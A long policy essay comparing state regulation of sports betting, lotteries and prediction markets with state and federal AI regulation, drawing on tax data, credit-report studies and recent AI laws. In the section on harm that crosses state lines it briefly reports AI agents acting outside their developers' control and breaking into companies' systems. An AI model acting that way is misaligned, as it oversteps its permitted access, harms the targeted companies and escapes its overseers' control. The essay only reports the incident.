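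The companies have less bargaining power once they have paid for licences and won customers. InGame reports an industry speaker's complaint that states promise one rate and then raise it, sometimes with little warning. In Illinois, FanDuel and DraftKings passed the new fee on to customers, and other companies set minimum bets. The state's betting tax revenue still rose from $241 million in 2024 to $496 million in 2025. The Tax Foundation warns that rates can become high enough to drive bettors to illegal sites. This limits how far states can raise them, but no state appears to have cut its rate for that reason.

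States competed to legalise gambling because a neighbour's decision to do so exposed them to costs, but they did not compete on tax because their customers had no convenient alternative. Prediction markets have changed that by offering every customer a product that state betting taxes do not reach. The American Gaming Association, which represents the casinos and sportsbooks losing business, estimates that these markets have already displaced about $1.7 billion in state betting taxes (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets are eating into states' gambling revenues*). That figure probably assumes that much of the trading would otherwise have gone through sportsbooks. By a more modest calculation, New York would lose $66 million a year if 5 percent of its betting moved to prediction markets.

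About 14 states have sued to shut prediction markets down, and at least seven have proposed or passed taxes on them. Kentucky will charge 14.25 percent of transaction fees from January 2027, and North Carolina 6 percent of net trading fees. A New York bill would tax fee revenue at 10 percent and use the money for pre-kindergarten classes (Tupikova, *New York Bill Would Tax Prediction Market Fee Revenue at 10%*, 2026). ReadWrite's *New York bill would tax prediction markets at 10%* (2026) describes the bill as an alternative to a ban. New York charges sportsbooks 51 percent of what they win from customers. The two taxes have different bases, but the gap suggests that legislators will accept much less from a company that may not need their permission. If the courts side with the exchanges, sportsbooks will have a good argument for lower rates, and the tax competition that never developed between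 states could develop between the states and a federal licence.

### Good causes and budget gains

Betting taxes make up less than 1 percent of total tax revenue in most states, Grigera Naón reports. That is a small reward for legalising an activity that many voters consider harmful. But states often promise the money to schools, treatment programmes or services for the elderly, which gives every group that receives it a reason to defend betting. Receipts have also grown nearly fivefold in under four years. In *Quarterly Summary of State and Local Tax Revenue Shows Nationwide Surge* (2025), the U.S. Census Bureau puts them at $190 million for the third quarter of 2021 and $917 million for the spring quarter of 2025. The Bond Buyer, a public finance newspaper, suggested in 2026 that gambling taxes could provide some relief as federal cuts to Medicaid and food aid reach state budgets.

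Moral and budget arguments about gambling have often conflicted, and supporters have responded by giving the money a moral purpose. Many states, for example, promised lottery profits to schools. Coughlin and colleagues cite evidence that states spending less per pupil were more likely to adopt a lottery, so the need was often real.

A state can keep its promise to spend lottery money on schools while cutting their ordinary budget. Suppose a state plans to spend $10 billion on schools and then receives $500 million from a new lottery. If legislators move $300 million of the ordinary school budget to roads, every lottery dollar still goes to schools, but schools gain only $200 million. The economists William Evans and Ping Zhang found in 2007 that earmarked lottery money did raise school spending, but by less than a dollar for each dollar earmarked. Poorer households also spend more on lotteries.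 A 1999 report for the federal gambling commission found that people in households earning under $10,000 a year spent an average of $597 a year on lotteries, compared with $196 in households earning over $100,000. Some economists have argued that lotteries appeal to better-off voters because they reduce the pressure to raise other taxes.

Legislators may also be wrong to expect that legalising sports betting will raise revenue. Coombs and colleagues compared lottery revenue before and after states legalised sports betting with revenue in states that had not yet done so, and found that it fell by 10 to 13 percent, mostly after the first few years. State lotteries earned $29.7 billion after prizes and costs in the 2024 fiscal year, more than ten times what states collected from sports betting. A state also keeps a much larger share of a dollar spent on a lottery ticket than of a dollar bet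 on a game. They therefore estimate that combined revenue from lotteries and sports betting fell, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure of the direction. An earlier study of eighteen states found no significant loss in the short run, which fits a delayed effect.

Spending on problem gambling also suggests how revenue affects states' priorities. New York law sets aside $6 million a year from online betting taxes to treat and prevent gambling problems, less than half of 1 percent of what those taxes raised in 2025. A deposit limit or an advertising ban would reduce the state's income along with its residents' losses. But raising revenue can also help public health. Grady reports an analyst's view that New Jersey companies could recover up to half the cost of the tax increase by offering fewer promotions, and fewer free bets would probably mean fewer new gamblers.

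### The sports leagues change sides

The leagues went through a similar change. They had pushed for the 1992 freeze on sports betting and defended it in court against New Jersey, but in 2014 Adam Silver, the commissioner of the National Basketball Association (NBA), called for legal, regulated betting under federal rules, although the NBA kept suing New Jersey. Shortly before the Supreme Court ruled, the NBA and Major League Baseball asked state legislatures for 1 percent of every bet, which they called an integrity fee, but no state gave them one.

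Betting companies paid the leagues instead. The NBA signed a partnership with the casino company MGM Resorts in July 2018, about eleven weeks after the ruling. The National Football League made Caesars, DraftKings and FanDuel official partners in 2021. A study for the American Gaming Association estimated in 2018 that legal betting could bring the four largest leagues $4.2 billion a year, mainly because people who bet on games watch more of them. Jonathan Cohen writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer that leagues now build betting into their broadcasts.

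The leagues' change of position is partly defensible. Once the law was struck down, they could not stop betting, and legal sportsbooks can report suspicious bets that an illegal bookmaker would hide. But the danger to players and referees did not shrink in 2018. The leagues' financial interest reversed that year, and their opposition disappeared almost at once. An industry's principled case for federal or state control is therefore weak evidence unless the industry would also make it against its own interest.

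### Federal money and federal motives

The federal government collects a 0.25 percent excise tax on every legal sports bet, which raised over $375 million in 2024, according to Mack. It reserves none of this money for treating gambling addiction, although members of Congress have proposed setting aside half. The revenue is tiny next to a federal budget of about $7 trillion, so federal officials have less reason than governors to depend on it.

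Federal officials have other interests, however. Cohen notes that President Trump directly backs the CFTC's support for prediction markets, and that his son, Donald Trump Jr., has financial stakes in both Kalshi and Polymarket. That does not prove that the agency's legal position is insincere, since its lawyers have a serious reading of the statute. But a state that taxes sportsbooks publishes the rate and the receipts, while a family investment is much harder for voters to weigh.

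### AI companies and state legislatures

The states' financial interest in AI is less direct and, in some places, larger. California has no special tax on AI models, but it relies heavily on income tax, and technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. In late 2024 the California legislature's budget adviser estimated that share-based pay at four technology companies alone produced almost a tenth of the state's income tax withholding. A fall in share prices therefore leaves less money for California's schools. Smith and two co-authors report a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the November midterms.

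California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was much stricter than the state's current law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

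Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill regulated models by size and ignored how people used them, so it would miss a small model in a dangerous setting. This criticism is fair, and many researchers shared it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size but mostly requires companies to produce documents. The burden on companies had apparently mattered more to him than the size thresholds.

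Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that resembled Colorado's act on discrimination by automated systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, arguing that it would discourage new jobs and investment. Texas legislators started with a broad bill of the same type and passed a much narrower one. Colorado replaced its act before companies had to comply. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

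Industry lobbying preceded each of these changes. The governors gave other reasons too, and a bill that companies dislike can also be badly drafted. But all five changes favored the companies, and the payoff table rests on the same fear of losing investment. It is less clear whether that fear was justified. California's law applies to developers wherever they are based, so OpenAI could not have escaped SB 1047 by moving to Texas while still offering its models to Californians.

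Companies have also started spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light, national rules. It named Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety regulation and is co-led by Brad Carson, the critic of the June 2026 draft. AI money supports both sides, though unequally, so candidates in either camp now have donors whose business depends on how AI is regulated.

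### The race for data centers

In AI, states compete most clearly for data centers. About three dozen states exempt the servers and other equipment inside them from sales tax. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up more than $900 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In less than two years, Texas raised its estimate of its exemption's 2025 cost from about $130 million to $1 billion. Legislators find it hard to stop granting these exemptions on their own. In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to pause new exemptions for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the pause because it might put investment at risk.

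States raced to legalize betting but kept their taxes on it high, because a sportsbook has to follow its customers. A data center, by contrast, can serve customers anywhere in the country from wherever land and electricity are cheap, so its owner can play states against one another for lower taxes. States undercut one another for activity that businesses or customers can easily move to another state.

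An AI developer selling a chatbot is closer to the sportsbook. To avoid Illinois's rules on therapy, it would have to give up its customers there, because moving its offices would not be enough. Data centers could still affect AI rules through politics, because a governor who wants a company's next building may hesitate to regulate its products. Virginia's veto looks like an example, since Youngkin spoke of investment and the state depends on data centers more than any other. But the vetoed bill would not have changed the work a data center in Virginia does, and there is no direct evidence that any company threatened to build elsewhere.

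### Why frontier laws spread anyway

New York copied California's frontier AI law within three months, and Illinois added outside audits in July 2026. If states were racing to the bottom on frontier AI, other states would have advertised that they had no such law. In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules from a large market the "California effect," after the state's car pollution standards, which companies and other states gradually adopted. Companies that already comply with a strict rule have little reason to fight it elsewhere.

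The three states do not border one another, so nobody was trying to stop residents from crossing a state line. Legislators copied a text that had already survived the industry's objections, which fits Berry and Berry's point about information and political cover better than their point about lost revenue. Copying such a text also limits how strict the laws can become, and the CSIS study found that the most demanding state bills failed. The evidence so far fits a pattern in which weak laws slowly become stricter, with companies able to block large steps but not small ones.

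Betting and frontier AI also differ in who bears the harm. Most of the harm from betting stays with the gambler's family and state, while a catastrophe involving an AI model could affect the whole country. A state that regulates frontier developers takes on the full political burden but receives only part of the benefit, so every state has a reason to do too little, even if states don't undercut one another. This is a better argument for federal rules than undercutting is. It supports a federal minimum more directly than a ceiling, since a minimum would correct for this and leave states free to do more.

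### Would federal control remove the conflict of interest?

Federal control would weaken some of these pressures. Congress does not lose a data center that moves from Virginia to Ohio, and a company cannot escape federal law by moving to another state. A federal agency would also be less exposed to pressure from a single large employer than a small state's government would be.

Other conflicts would take their place. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, treats state rules as an obstacle to staying ahead of China. In the payoff table, China replaces the neighbouring state. Each country may prefer that both move carefully, but each fears being the only one to slow down. The reasoning is the same, but the stakes are higher because no higher government can impose a common rule on the United States and China, as Congress can on East and West.

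The federal government has also begun to take a share of revenue from AI chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, and in December Trump allowed sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip in return for a 25 percent share. Officials who block a chip export as too dangerous may now also give up revenue for the Treasury, much as state regulators who limit betting reduce their state's tax revenue. The government is also a large customer of AI companies. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 the department broke with Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

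Federal control would therefore move the conflict of interest to the federal government and concentrate it there. States' interests now differ, and so do their laws. California, home to most of the leading developers, vetoed the strictest bill, while Illinois, where none of them has its headquarters, passed the only law that requires outside audits. Two states are thin evidence, but gambling has a similar pattern, since Nevada's senators defended its sportsbooks in Congress while members from other states tried to restrict them. When fifty governments decide, a company has to persuade many officials who owe it nothing. Under a federal ceiling, it would have to persuade only Congress and the agency in charge, and a success there would apply in Illinois as well.

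## What have state experiments with sports betting taught?

State experiments have shown fairly clearly that online sports betting pushes a small share of people into debt, and that betting in person does much less damage. They have shown far less about which safeguards work, because few states tried strict ones. Most states that tightened their rules did so for reasons other than the research.

### States as laboratories

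In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone starting an ice business to get a licence. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state should be free to act as a laboratory and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Other states can copy a policy that works and avoid one that fails. Rubenstein makes a similar case for state AI laws. He values a federal system for its ability to adapt, though he does not assume that the states will get AI right.

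The main objection is that states have little reason to experiment. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that politicians seeking reelection avoid risky policies, especially when they can wait for another state to go first. Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy revisited the problem in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009). Suppose a trial would cost one state $10 million, and the lesson would be worth $6 million to that state and to each of ten others. The eleven states together would gain a net $56 million, but the state running the trial would lose $4 million, so no state would run it.

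This objection hardly applies to legalising sports betting, which states did for the tax revenue. It applies much better to safeguards, because a state that caps deposits loses revenue at once, while every other state learns from the result without losing any. It also applies to research. Ripon Advance's *Moore introduces bipartisan bill to study gambling addiction* (2026) notes that no federal agency has the job or the money to lead national research on gambling. The bill would fund such a study for up to three years with 10 percent of the federal tax on sports bets, about $37 million a year at 2024 receipts. Until such a study is funded, the evidence depends on what universities, private foundations and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York choose to study.

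### How different start dates allow a comparison

Because states legalised sports betting at different times, researchers can compare states that had legalised it with those that had not. If every state had legalised it on the same day, researchers could not easily separate its effects from those of other changes that year.

Suppose 10 percent of adults are behind on a debt in both Ohio and a state without legal betting. After Ohio legalises, its share rises to 11.5 percent, while the other state's rises to 11 percent. Something other than betting, perhaps higher interest rates, added a point in both states, so researchers attribute only the remaining half point to betting. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without legalisation, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore check whether the shares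 moved together before Ohio legalised.

Several things can bias the result. States choose when to legalise, and a state with a weakening economy may legalise for the revenue just as its residents fall behind on their debts. Some residents of the comparison state also bet across the border, which makes the measured effect too small. An older version of the method uses early legalisers as a comparison for later ones. If betting is still increasing debts in New Jersey, comparing Ohio with New Jersey understates the effect in Ohio. Newer methods compare each state only with states that have not yet legalised.

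The pandemic is harder to account for, since most launches took place between 2019 and 2023. Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the best-known studies cover a period when saving and borrowing were very abnormal, InGame reports. He may be partly right, because lockdowns and relief payments varied between states, whereas a shock that hit every state equally would cancel out in the comparison.

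This kind of research is also becoming harder because Kalshi now sells sports contracts nationwide, so states without legal sportsbooks no longer offer a clean comparison. Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, much of it on sport, reached nearly $50 billion in June, up from $2 billion in early 2025.

### Debt, bankruptcy and savings

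*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) uses bank and card transactions from 230,171 households to study all 26 launches of online betting between August 2018 and September 2023. After a launch, the average household's betting deposits rose by about $25 a quarter, and the money it moved into investment accounts fell by about 14 percent compared with households elsewhere. Spending on lotteries and online poker did not fall, so betting did not simply replace other gambling. Among households that were already short of money, credit card balances rose by about $368, or 8 percent of the average balance.

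*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used credit reports from about 7 million people, a 2 percent sample of American adults with a credit file, to measure separately the effects of legalising any sports betting and of allowing it online. Credit scores fell and bankruptcies rose in both cases, but the damage was much greater where people could bet online.

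Both teams have since published their work in leading journals, and their estimates changed considerably before publication. The figures below come from the two papers and three accounts of their various versions. *Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026) summarises the research for the American Institute for Boys and Men. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* is a chapter of an online guide to marketing research. Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* comes from Focus on the Family, a Christian group that campaigns against gambling.

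| Effect of online betting | Team | Earlier versions | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average credit score | Hollenbeck | 2.75 points (2025) | About 12 points |
| Rise in bankruptcies | Hollenbeck | 28% (2024), 10% (2025) | About 25% |
| Fall in money invested | Baker | 14% (2024) | About 20% |
| Investment lost per dollar bet | Baker | Just under $1 (2024) | About 20 cents |

Every version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* finds harm, but the size of that harm is much less certain. The estimates changed partly because the version published in *Management Science* made a narrower comparison, measuring the effect of adding online betting in states that already had in-person betting.

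Even so, the 12-point figure is hard to believe as an average for a whole population. About 8 percent of the households in Baker's sample used betting apps. If only people like them were affected, their credit scores would have had to fall by an average of 150 points, on a scale from 300 to 850.

Goss and Mangrum, using a different set of credit reports and allowing for betting across borders, found that the median credit score fell by only about one point. A median can stay nearly unchanged even if a few people lose heavily, so they also looked at late payments. The share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7 percent. Borrowers under 40 accounted for the increase.

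Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports that only about 3 percent of people took up online betting because of legalisation. If these new bettors account for the whole increase in late payments, their own rate of late payment rose by about 10 percentage points, roughly double the normal rate.

That probably overstates the harm to each new bettor, because people who already gambled can also get into trouble when betting moves to their phones. McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur (2024), in *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk*, followed the spending of 1.2 million people in 23 states. In the paper's April 2026 revision, the launch of online betting raised average spending by only $3.64 a month, and new users accounted for less than 12 percent of the increase. Low earners were much more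 likely than high earners to start spending a large share of their income on gambling.

Critics think researchers and journalists have made too much of these results. In *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations*, Walker and Evans find serious flaws in the methods of three papers that circulated in 2024 and are often cited to legislators. The economist Kurt Rotthoff told InGame that a 0.3 percent fall in credit scores, the figure in an early Hollenbeck draft, is about as much as one person's score varies in a year. That comparison is misleading because individual ups and downs mostly cancel out in an average of millions of people.

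Rotthoff also objects that the studies cannot show whether the people who bet are the people who got into financial trouble. That is true of studies based on credit reports, which do not record bets, but it is less of a problem for Baker's data, which cover betting and saving in the same household. Rotthoff is right that the rise in bankruptcies is tiny as a share of the population. Hollenbeck's team estimates one extra bankruptcy for every 10,000 consumers, which still comes to roughly 30,000 a year nationwide.

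### Addiction and health

According to Public Health Post's *Sportsbooks*, Atharva Yeola and colleagues counted online searches that combined "gambling" with words such as "addiction" or "hotline" to see whether more people were seeking help. They compared the totals with the trend before sportsbooks opened and found that searches were about 23 percent above it nationwide. CBS News' *Online searches for gambling addiction surge as sports betting expands, study finds* reports state increases ranging from 30 percent in Virginia to 67 percent in Ohio, and a much greater effect from online sportsbooks than from physical ones.

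People can search for help or call the national problem-gambling hotline without being addicted, and betting advertisements carry helpline numbers, so more advertising may increase both searches and calls. However, *Let it Ride!* (Ozer, Greenwood and Gopal, 2026) found that calls rose after states legalised online betting, but not after they legalised physical sportsbooks, which also advertise. The online guide gives the increase as about 23 percent. Advertising alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the increase, although online companies advertise far more.

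The three researchers also found a link between online betting and suicide. This finding should be treated with more caution because an earlier study by Taylor and others was inconclusive on the question.

Other studies have found mixed effects or no significant ones. Sasaki and colleagues describe a study in which mental health improved among men aged 18 to 24 after legalisation and worsened among men aged 30 to 34, with no clear effect on women. Another study followed 112 bettors for two years and found no significant increase in problem gambling in states that legalised, but with so few people it could easily have missed a real increase.

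### Did anyone act on the findings?

Some of the politicians who legalised betting regret it. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio has said he would not do it again, and John Keenan, a Massachusetts state senator who voted for legalisation, now sponsors a bill to restrict betting. The share of adults who told the Pew Research Center that legal sports betting was bad for society also rose, from 34 percent in 2022 to 43 percent in 2025. Among men under 30, it rose from 22 to 47 percent.

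The laws have changed less. The table draws mainly on Sasaki and colleagues and shows where matters stood in January 2026.

| Subject | Rules in force | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Maine bars public advertising of bonus offers (2023) | New York bill with a similar ban |
| Credit card deposits | Tennessee, Iowa and Massachusetts barred them when they legalised betting | National ban in the SAFE Bet Act |
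| Types of bet | Ohio banned bets on individual college players (2024) | New Jersey ban on bets on the next play; Massachusetts ban on all bets during games |
| Spending limits | Vermont makes companies offer optional limits (2023), as do many other states | New York limits that apply unless the customer opts out; Massachusetts checks on what customers can afford |
| Taxes | Several states raised rates between 2023 and 2026 | Ohio rate of 40 percent, to fund sports construction |

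All the rules in force except the tax increases were adopted before the main studies began to circulate in mid-2024. States raised taxes mostly for budget reasons. Ohio banned bets on individual college players after a request from the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), the governing body of college sport, which was worried about bettors harassing athletes. Maryland, Louisiana and Vermont made similar changes in 2024. Scandals have prompted action faster than research has. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland pitchers with rigging pitches for bettors, and within days the main sportsbooks agreed with Major League Baseball to cap bets on single pitches at $200.

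Credit cards are a partial exception, though a company made the largest change. DraftKings stopped taking credit card deposits nationwide in August 2025, weeks after Massachusetts fined it for accepting them there. Ending these deposits may help less than it seems to. Sasaki and colleagues report that Britain's 2020 credit card ban made betting less convenient but did not always change how people gambled, and that Australia's 2024 ban had the least effect on the heaviest bettors.

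Researchers have to rely on Britain, Australia and Germany for much of their evidence about safeguards, because American states have rarely tried strict ones. The states varied mainly in when they legalised betting, whether they allowed it online and how much they taxed it. Researchers can therefore tell a legislature a good deal about whether to allow betting on phones, but little about how low to set a deposit limit. Rose-Ackerman's argument would lead us to expect this gap.

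The evidence also came late. The first careful estimates appeared in 2024, six years after the Supreme Court's ruling, and by then 38 states had legalised betting in some form. Most of the country ran the experiment at once, instead of one state going first while the others watched, as Brandeis imagined. Legislators who have the results are not always deterred by them. In November 2025 a bill to legalise mobile betting in Wisconsin passed committees in both houses before its supporters withdrew it from the agenda, according to Marquette Law School's *What the Research Shows about Mobile Sports Betting* (2025). The bill's opponents included the trade group for DraftKings and FanDuel, which had its own reasons for opposing it.

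### The SAFE Bet Act

Congress has not acted either. The SAFE Bet Act, a 2024 bill from Senator Blumenthal and Representative Tonko, would avoid PASPA's constitutional defect by banning the betting itself. According to *SAFE Bet Act*, from Tonko's office, the bill would ban sports betting nationwide except in states with Justice Department approval, so no state would have to pass or keep any law.

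To win approval under the bill, a state would have to meet federal minimums on advertising, affordability and AI. Companies could not take credit card deposits, and before letting customers bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in a month, they would have to check that those customers could afford it. States could still test stronger rules.

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Mack reports that it has not left committee and probably never will. In 2026 Blumenthal put similar minimum standards into a wider bill that would also undo the CFTC's attempt to override state gambling laws, according to his office's *Blumenthal introduces new legislation to regulate prediction markets*. Tonko was still campaigning in October 2026, when he published *I'm Fighting to Hold Betting Companies Accountable*. Both sponsors are Democrats, so they may get a better hearing in the new Congress,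 but the casino industry still opposes federal standards.

### Which state AI rules could be tested?

Rules on everyday uses of AI could produce evidence like the betting studies, if someone collects the data. Illinois bans therapy by chatbot and most states do not, so researchers could compare how crisis-line calls or hospital visits for self-harm changed after the ban in Illinois and in other states. They would need to know how many people in each state use chatbots for therapy, but no state publishes figures comparable to the monthly totals from betting regulators. From July 2027, California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will help, but researchers could not use a company's data to compare the effects of different state rules if it applied the same safeguards in every state.

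Hiring tools also suit state experiments in principle, because payroll records show whom employers hire. New York City's experience suggests that the main difficulty is telling which employers are complying. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. When researchers from Cornell and other institutions checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the rule, so nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking it. A state that wants to learn from such a law has to make companies disclose that they use the tools. It also has to let the law take effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 act on automated decisions before that happened, so nobody will find out whether the act would have reduced discrimination.

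Incident reports from frontier developers will provide a different sort of evidence, because the same few companies will report to California, New York and Illinois, leaving no similar companies outside the rules for comparison. An increase in reports could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Still, legislators could learn from the reports which failures are common, much as near-miss reports are used in aviation. They could also learn whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces worse information than California's 15-day deadline. The three laws are otherwise so similar that legislators will learn little from comparing them.

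Comparisons between states cannot show whether a law prevents catastrophes. If good rules cut the yearly chance of a major accident from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, as in the earlier calculation of patchwork costs, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 94 percent with the rules and 90 percent without them. A decade without an accident would be almost no evidence that the rules worked. Betting studies can detect small effects because thousands of people go bankrupt every month. An AI catastrophe could also harm people in every state, including those with better laws. Legislators will have to judge these laws by indirect evidence, such as whether auditors find serious weaknesses and companies fix them.

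Even where states can be compared, the comparison will be slow. Hollenbeck's team found that the financial harm from online betting emerged about two years after legalisation, and publication took longer still. By the time researchers have measured the effect of a 2026 chatbot law, companies will have replaced their models several times. The betting record also suggests that states will copy one another before they see the results. It supports letting states try different rules on AI use, but gives little reason to expect them to correct their mistakes quickly.

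### AI in betting apps

Bills on how sportsbooks use AI involve both gambling and AI regulation. Sportsbooks earn most of their money from a few customers. Sasaki and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* review that found that 0.5 percent of customers produced more than 70 percent of one major sportsbook's revenue. Software that tracks every bet can identify these customers and send them a bonus just after they lose. It could also detect when a customer is getting into trouble and suggest a break.

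Gambling Harm's *In Win For Sports Betting Regulation, Fed Omnibus Bill Ditches AI Moratorium* describes two state bills from 2025. Illinois's SB 2398 would bar sportsbooks from using AI to track wagers and target bettors with offers, or to create a gambling product. New York's S5537 would restrict push notifications and text messages that encourage gambling. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, said the AI moratorium the Senate had just rejected would have undermined her bill. She said she would welcome federal rules on sports betting, but "until we get there, we need the power to regulate."

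The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked the Illinois bill, which regulates AI by name. The House text exempted general laws, so New York might have saved its rule by restricting every message that urges people to bet, whether or not the company used AI to produce it. A ban on the bets themselves, such as the one New Jersey proposed for bets on the next play, would probably have survived for the same reason. Harry Levant of the Public Health Advocacy Institute, which helped draft the SAFE Bet Act, told Gambling Harm that companies can offer such bets only by using AI. States could therefore have limited some uses of AI in betting without mentioning AI, but not the personal targeting that worries Levant and Blumenthal most. The FRONTIER Act would not affect either state bill, since it concerns catastrophic risk.

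These bills could also produce better evidence than most AI laws, because sportsbooks already record every deposit and state regulators can demand the data. If Illinois banned AI targeting and Indiana did not, researchers could compare how much the same company's customers lost in each state, and look separately at the heaviest bettors. But the data would cover only licensed sportsbooks, so it would miss losses by customers who moved to prediction markets, which the Illinois rule might not reach.

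## Where does the comparison between gambling and AI break down?

The comparison is weakest for laws on how companies build frontier models. An accident with one of these models can harm people in every state, and judging the models' dangers takes knowledge that state agencies mostly lack. Gambling is a much better guide to laws on how people use AI, such as Illinois's ban on therapy by chatbot. AI also differs from gambling in how fast it changes and how free-speech law applies to it, but neither difference clearly favours federal control.

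### Harm that crosses state lines

Most of the harm from reckless betting falls on the bettor's family, creditors and neighbours, who can vote against the legislators who allowed it. A dangerous AI model, however, can hurt people who had no vote on the rules for its developer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acting outside their developers' control broke into companies' systems. A few weeks later, the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

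This weakens the case for states as laboratories, because Brandeis assumed that a failed experiment would not endanger the rest of the country. It also gives each state a reason to regulate too little. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, good rules avoided $40 million a year in expected accident losses. Illinois has less than 4 percent of the US population, so if losses fell evenly, its residents would receive about $1.5 million of that benefit. A legislature that counted only its own residents would accept very little cost for rules that mostly protect people in other states.

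A defender of the comparison can point out that the Louisiana Lottery also did most of its harm in other states. Congress responded by banning its tickets from the mail and left the other states' lottery bans in place. The federal ban added protection where Louisiana had provided too little, as federal minimum standards for AI would in states with weak rules. Cross-border harm is therefore a poor reason to stop Illinois from requiring AI audits.

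The reply is weaker for a state law that restricts the model itself. If California delayed the release of a useful medical model, patients in Florida would wait too, whereas Floridians lose nothing when California bans sports betting. Today's frontier AI laws mostly require documents and reports, so they do little harm to residents of other states.

### The missing state tradition

The states' long control of betting has helped them considerably in the prediction-market cases. State laws on how companies train their models have no such history. If Congress passed an AI statute that left unclear whether it overrode SB 53, a court would have less reason to side with California than it would to side with Nevada in a betting case. The states' recent wins against Kalshi are therefore weak evidence of how AI developers would fare in court.

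Much depends on whether a judge looks at the technology or at the harm the state wants to prevent. Rubenstein focuses on the harm and argues that most AI rules fall comfortably within the states' authority over health, safety and well-being. He cites *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), in which a Florida woman sued the maker of a failed pacemaker under state law. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed although a federal statute regulated medical devices. States had long protected patients, even though pacemakers were fairly new.

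In 2008, the Court ruled for the manufacturer in a similar case, *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the device in that case in detail before approving it, while the pacemaker in the 1996 case had reached the market through a quicker route for products similar to existing ones. By the same reasoning, states have a stronger claim to authority over AI models as long as no federal agency examines and approves them.

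Federal law, as well as tradition, supports state control over some uses of AI. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. A general federal AI law might therefore leave a state's rules on insurers' algorithms in force.

A tradition of state regulation would not protect SB 53 from a valid federal statute that expressly preempted it. Congress has passed no such statute, and until it does, states don't need that tradition to regulate AI because, as Rubenstein puts it, the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law.

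### Security and expertise

Gambling regulators can buy most of the technical help they need, because private laboratories can check a betting app or a slot machine. Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder, because testers may need classified information and few people have the skills. Fu and Phillips-Robins think federal agencies can attract such people far more easily than states can. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power. The FDA employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

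The federal government's habit of deferring to the states on gambling is therefore a poor guide to who should oversee the most dangerous AI models. But this argument holds only if the federal government has the expertise to oversee them and uses it.

The main federal office for testing AI models is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements and also evaluates foreign models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in the spring of 2026, and the center renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out the center's duties and that nobody in the government or the companies has to act on its findings.

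CAISI had little influence in June, when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center had apparently tested the model days earlier, but according to Transformer, a contest among the president's advisers mainly shaped the decision. That month, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

CAISI's $15 million for this year includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The center has roughly 30 staff, according to KEYT, a California television station. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on their models this year list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

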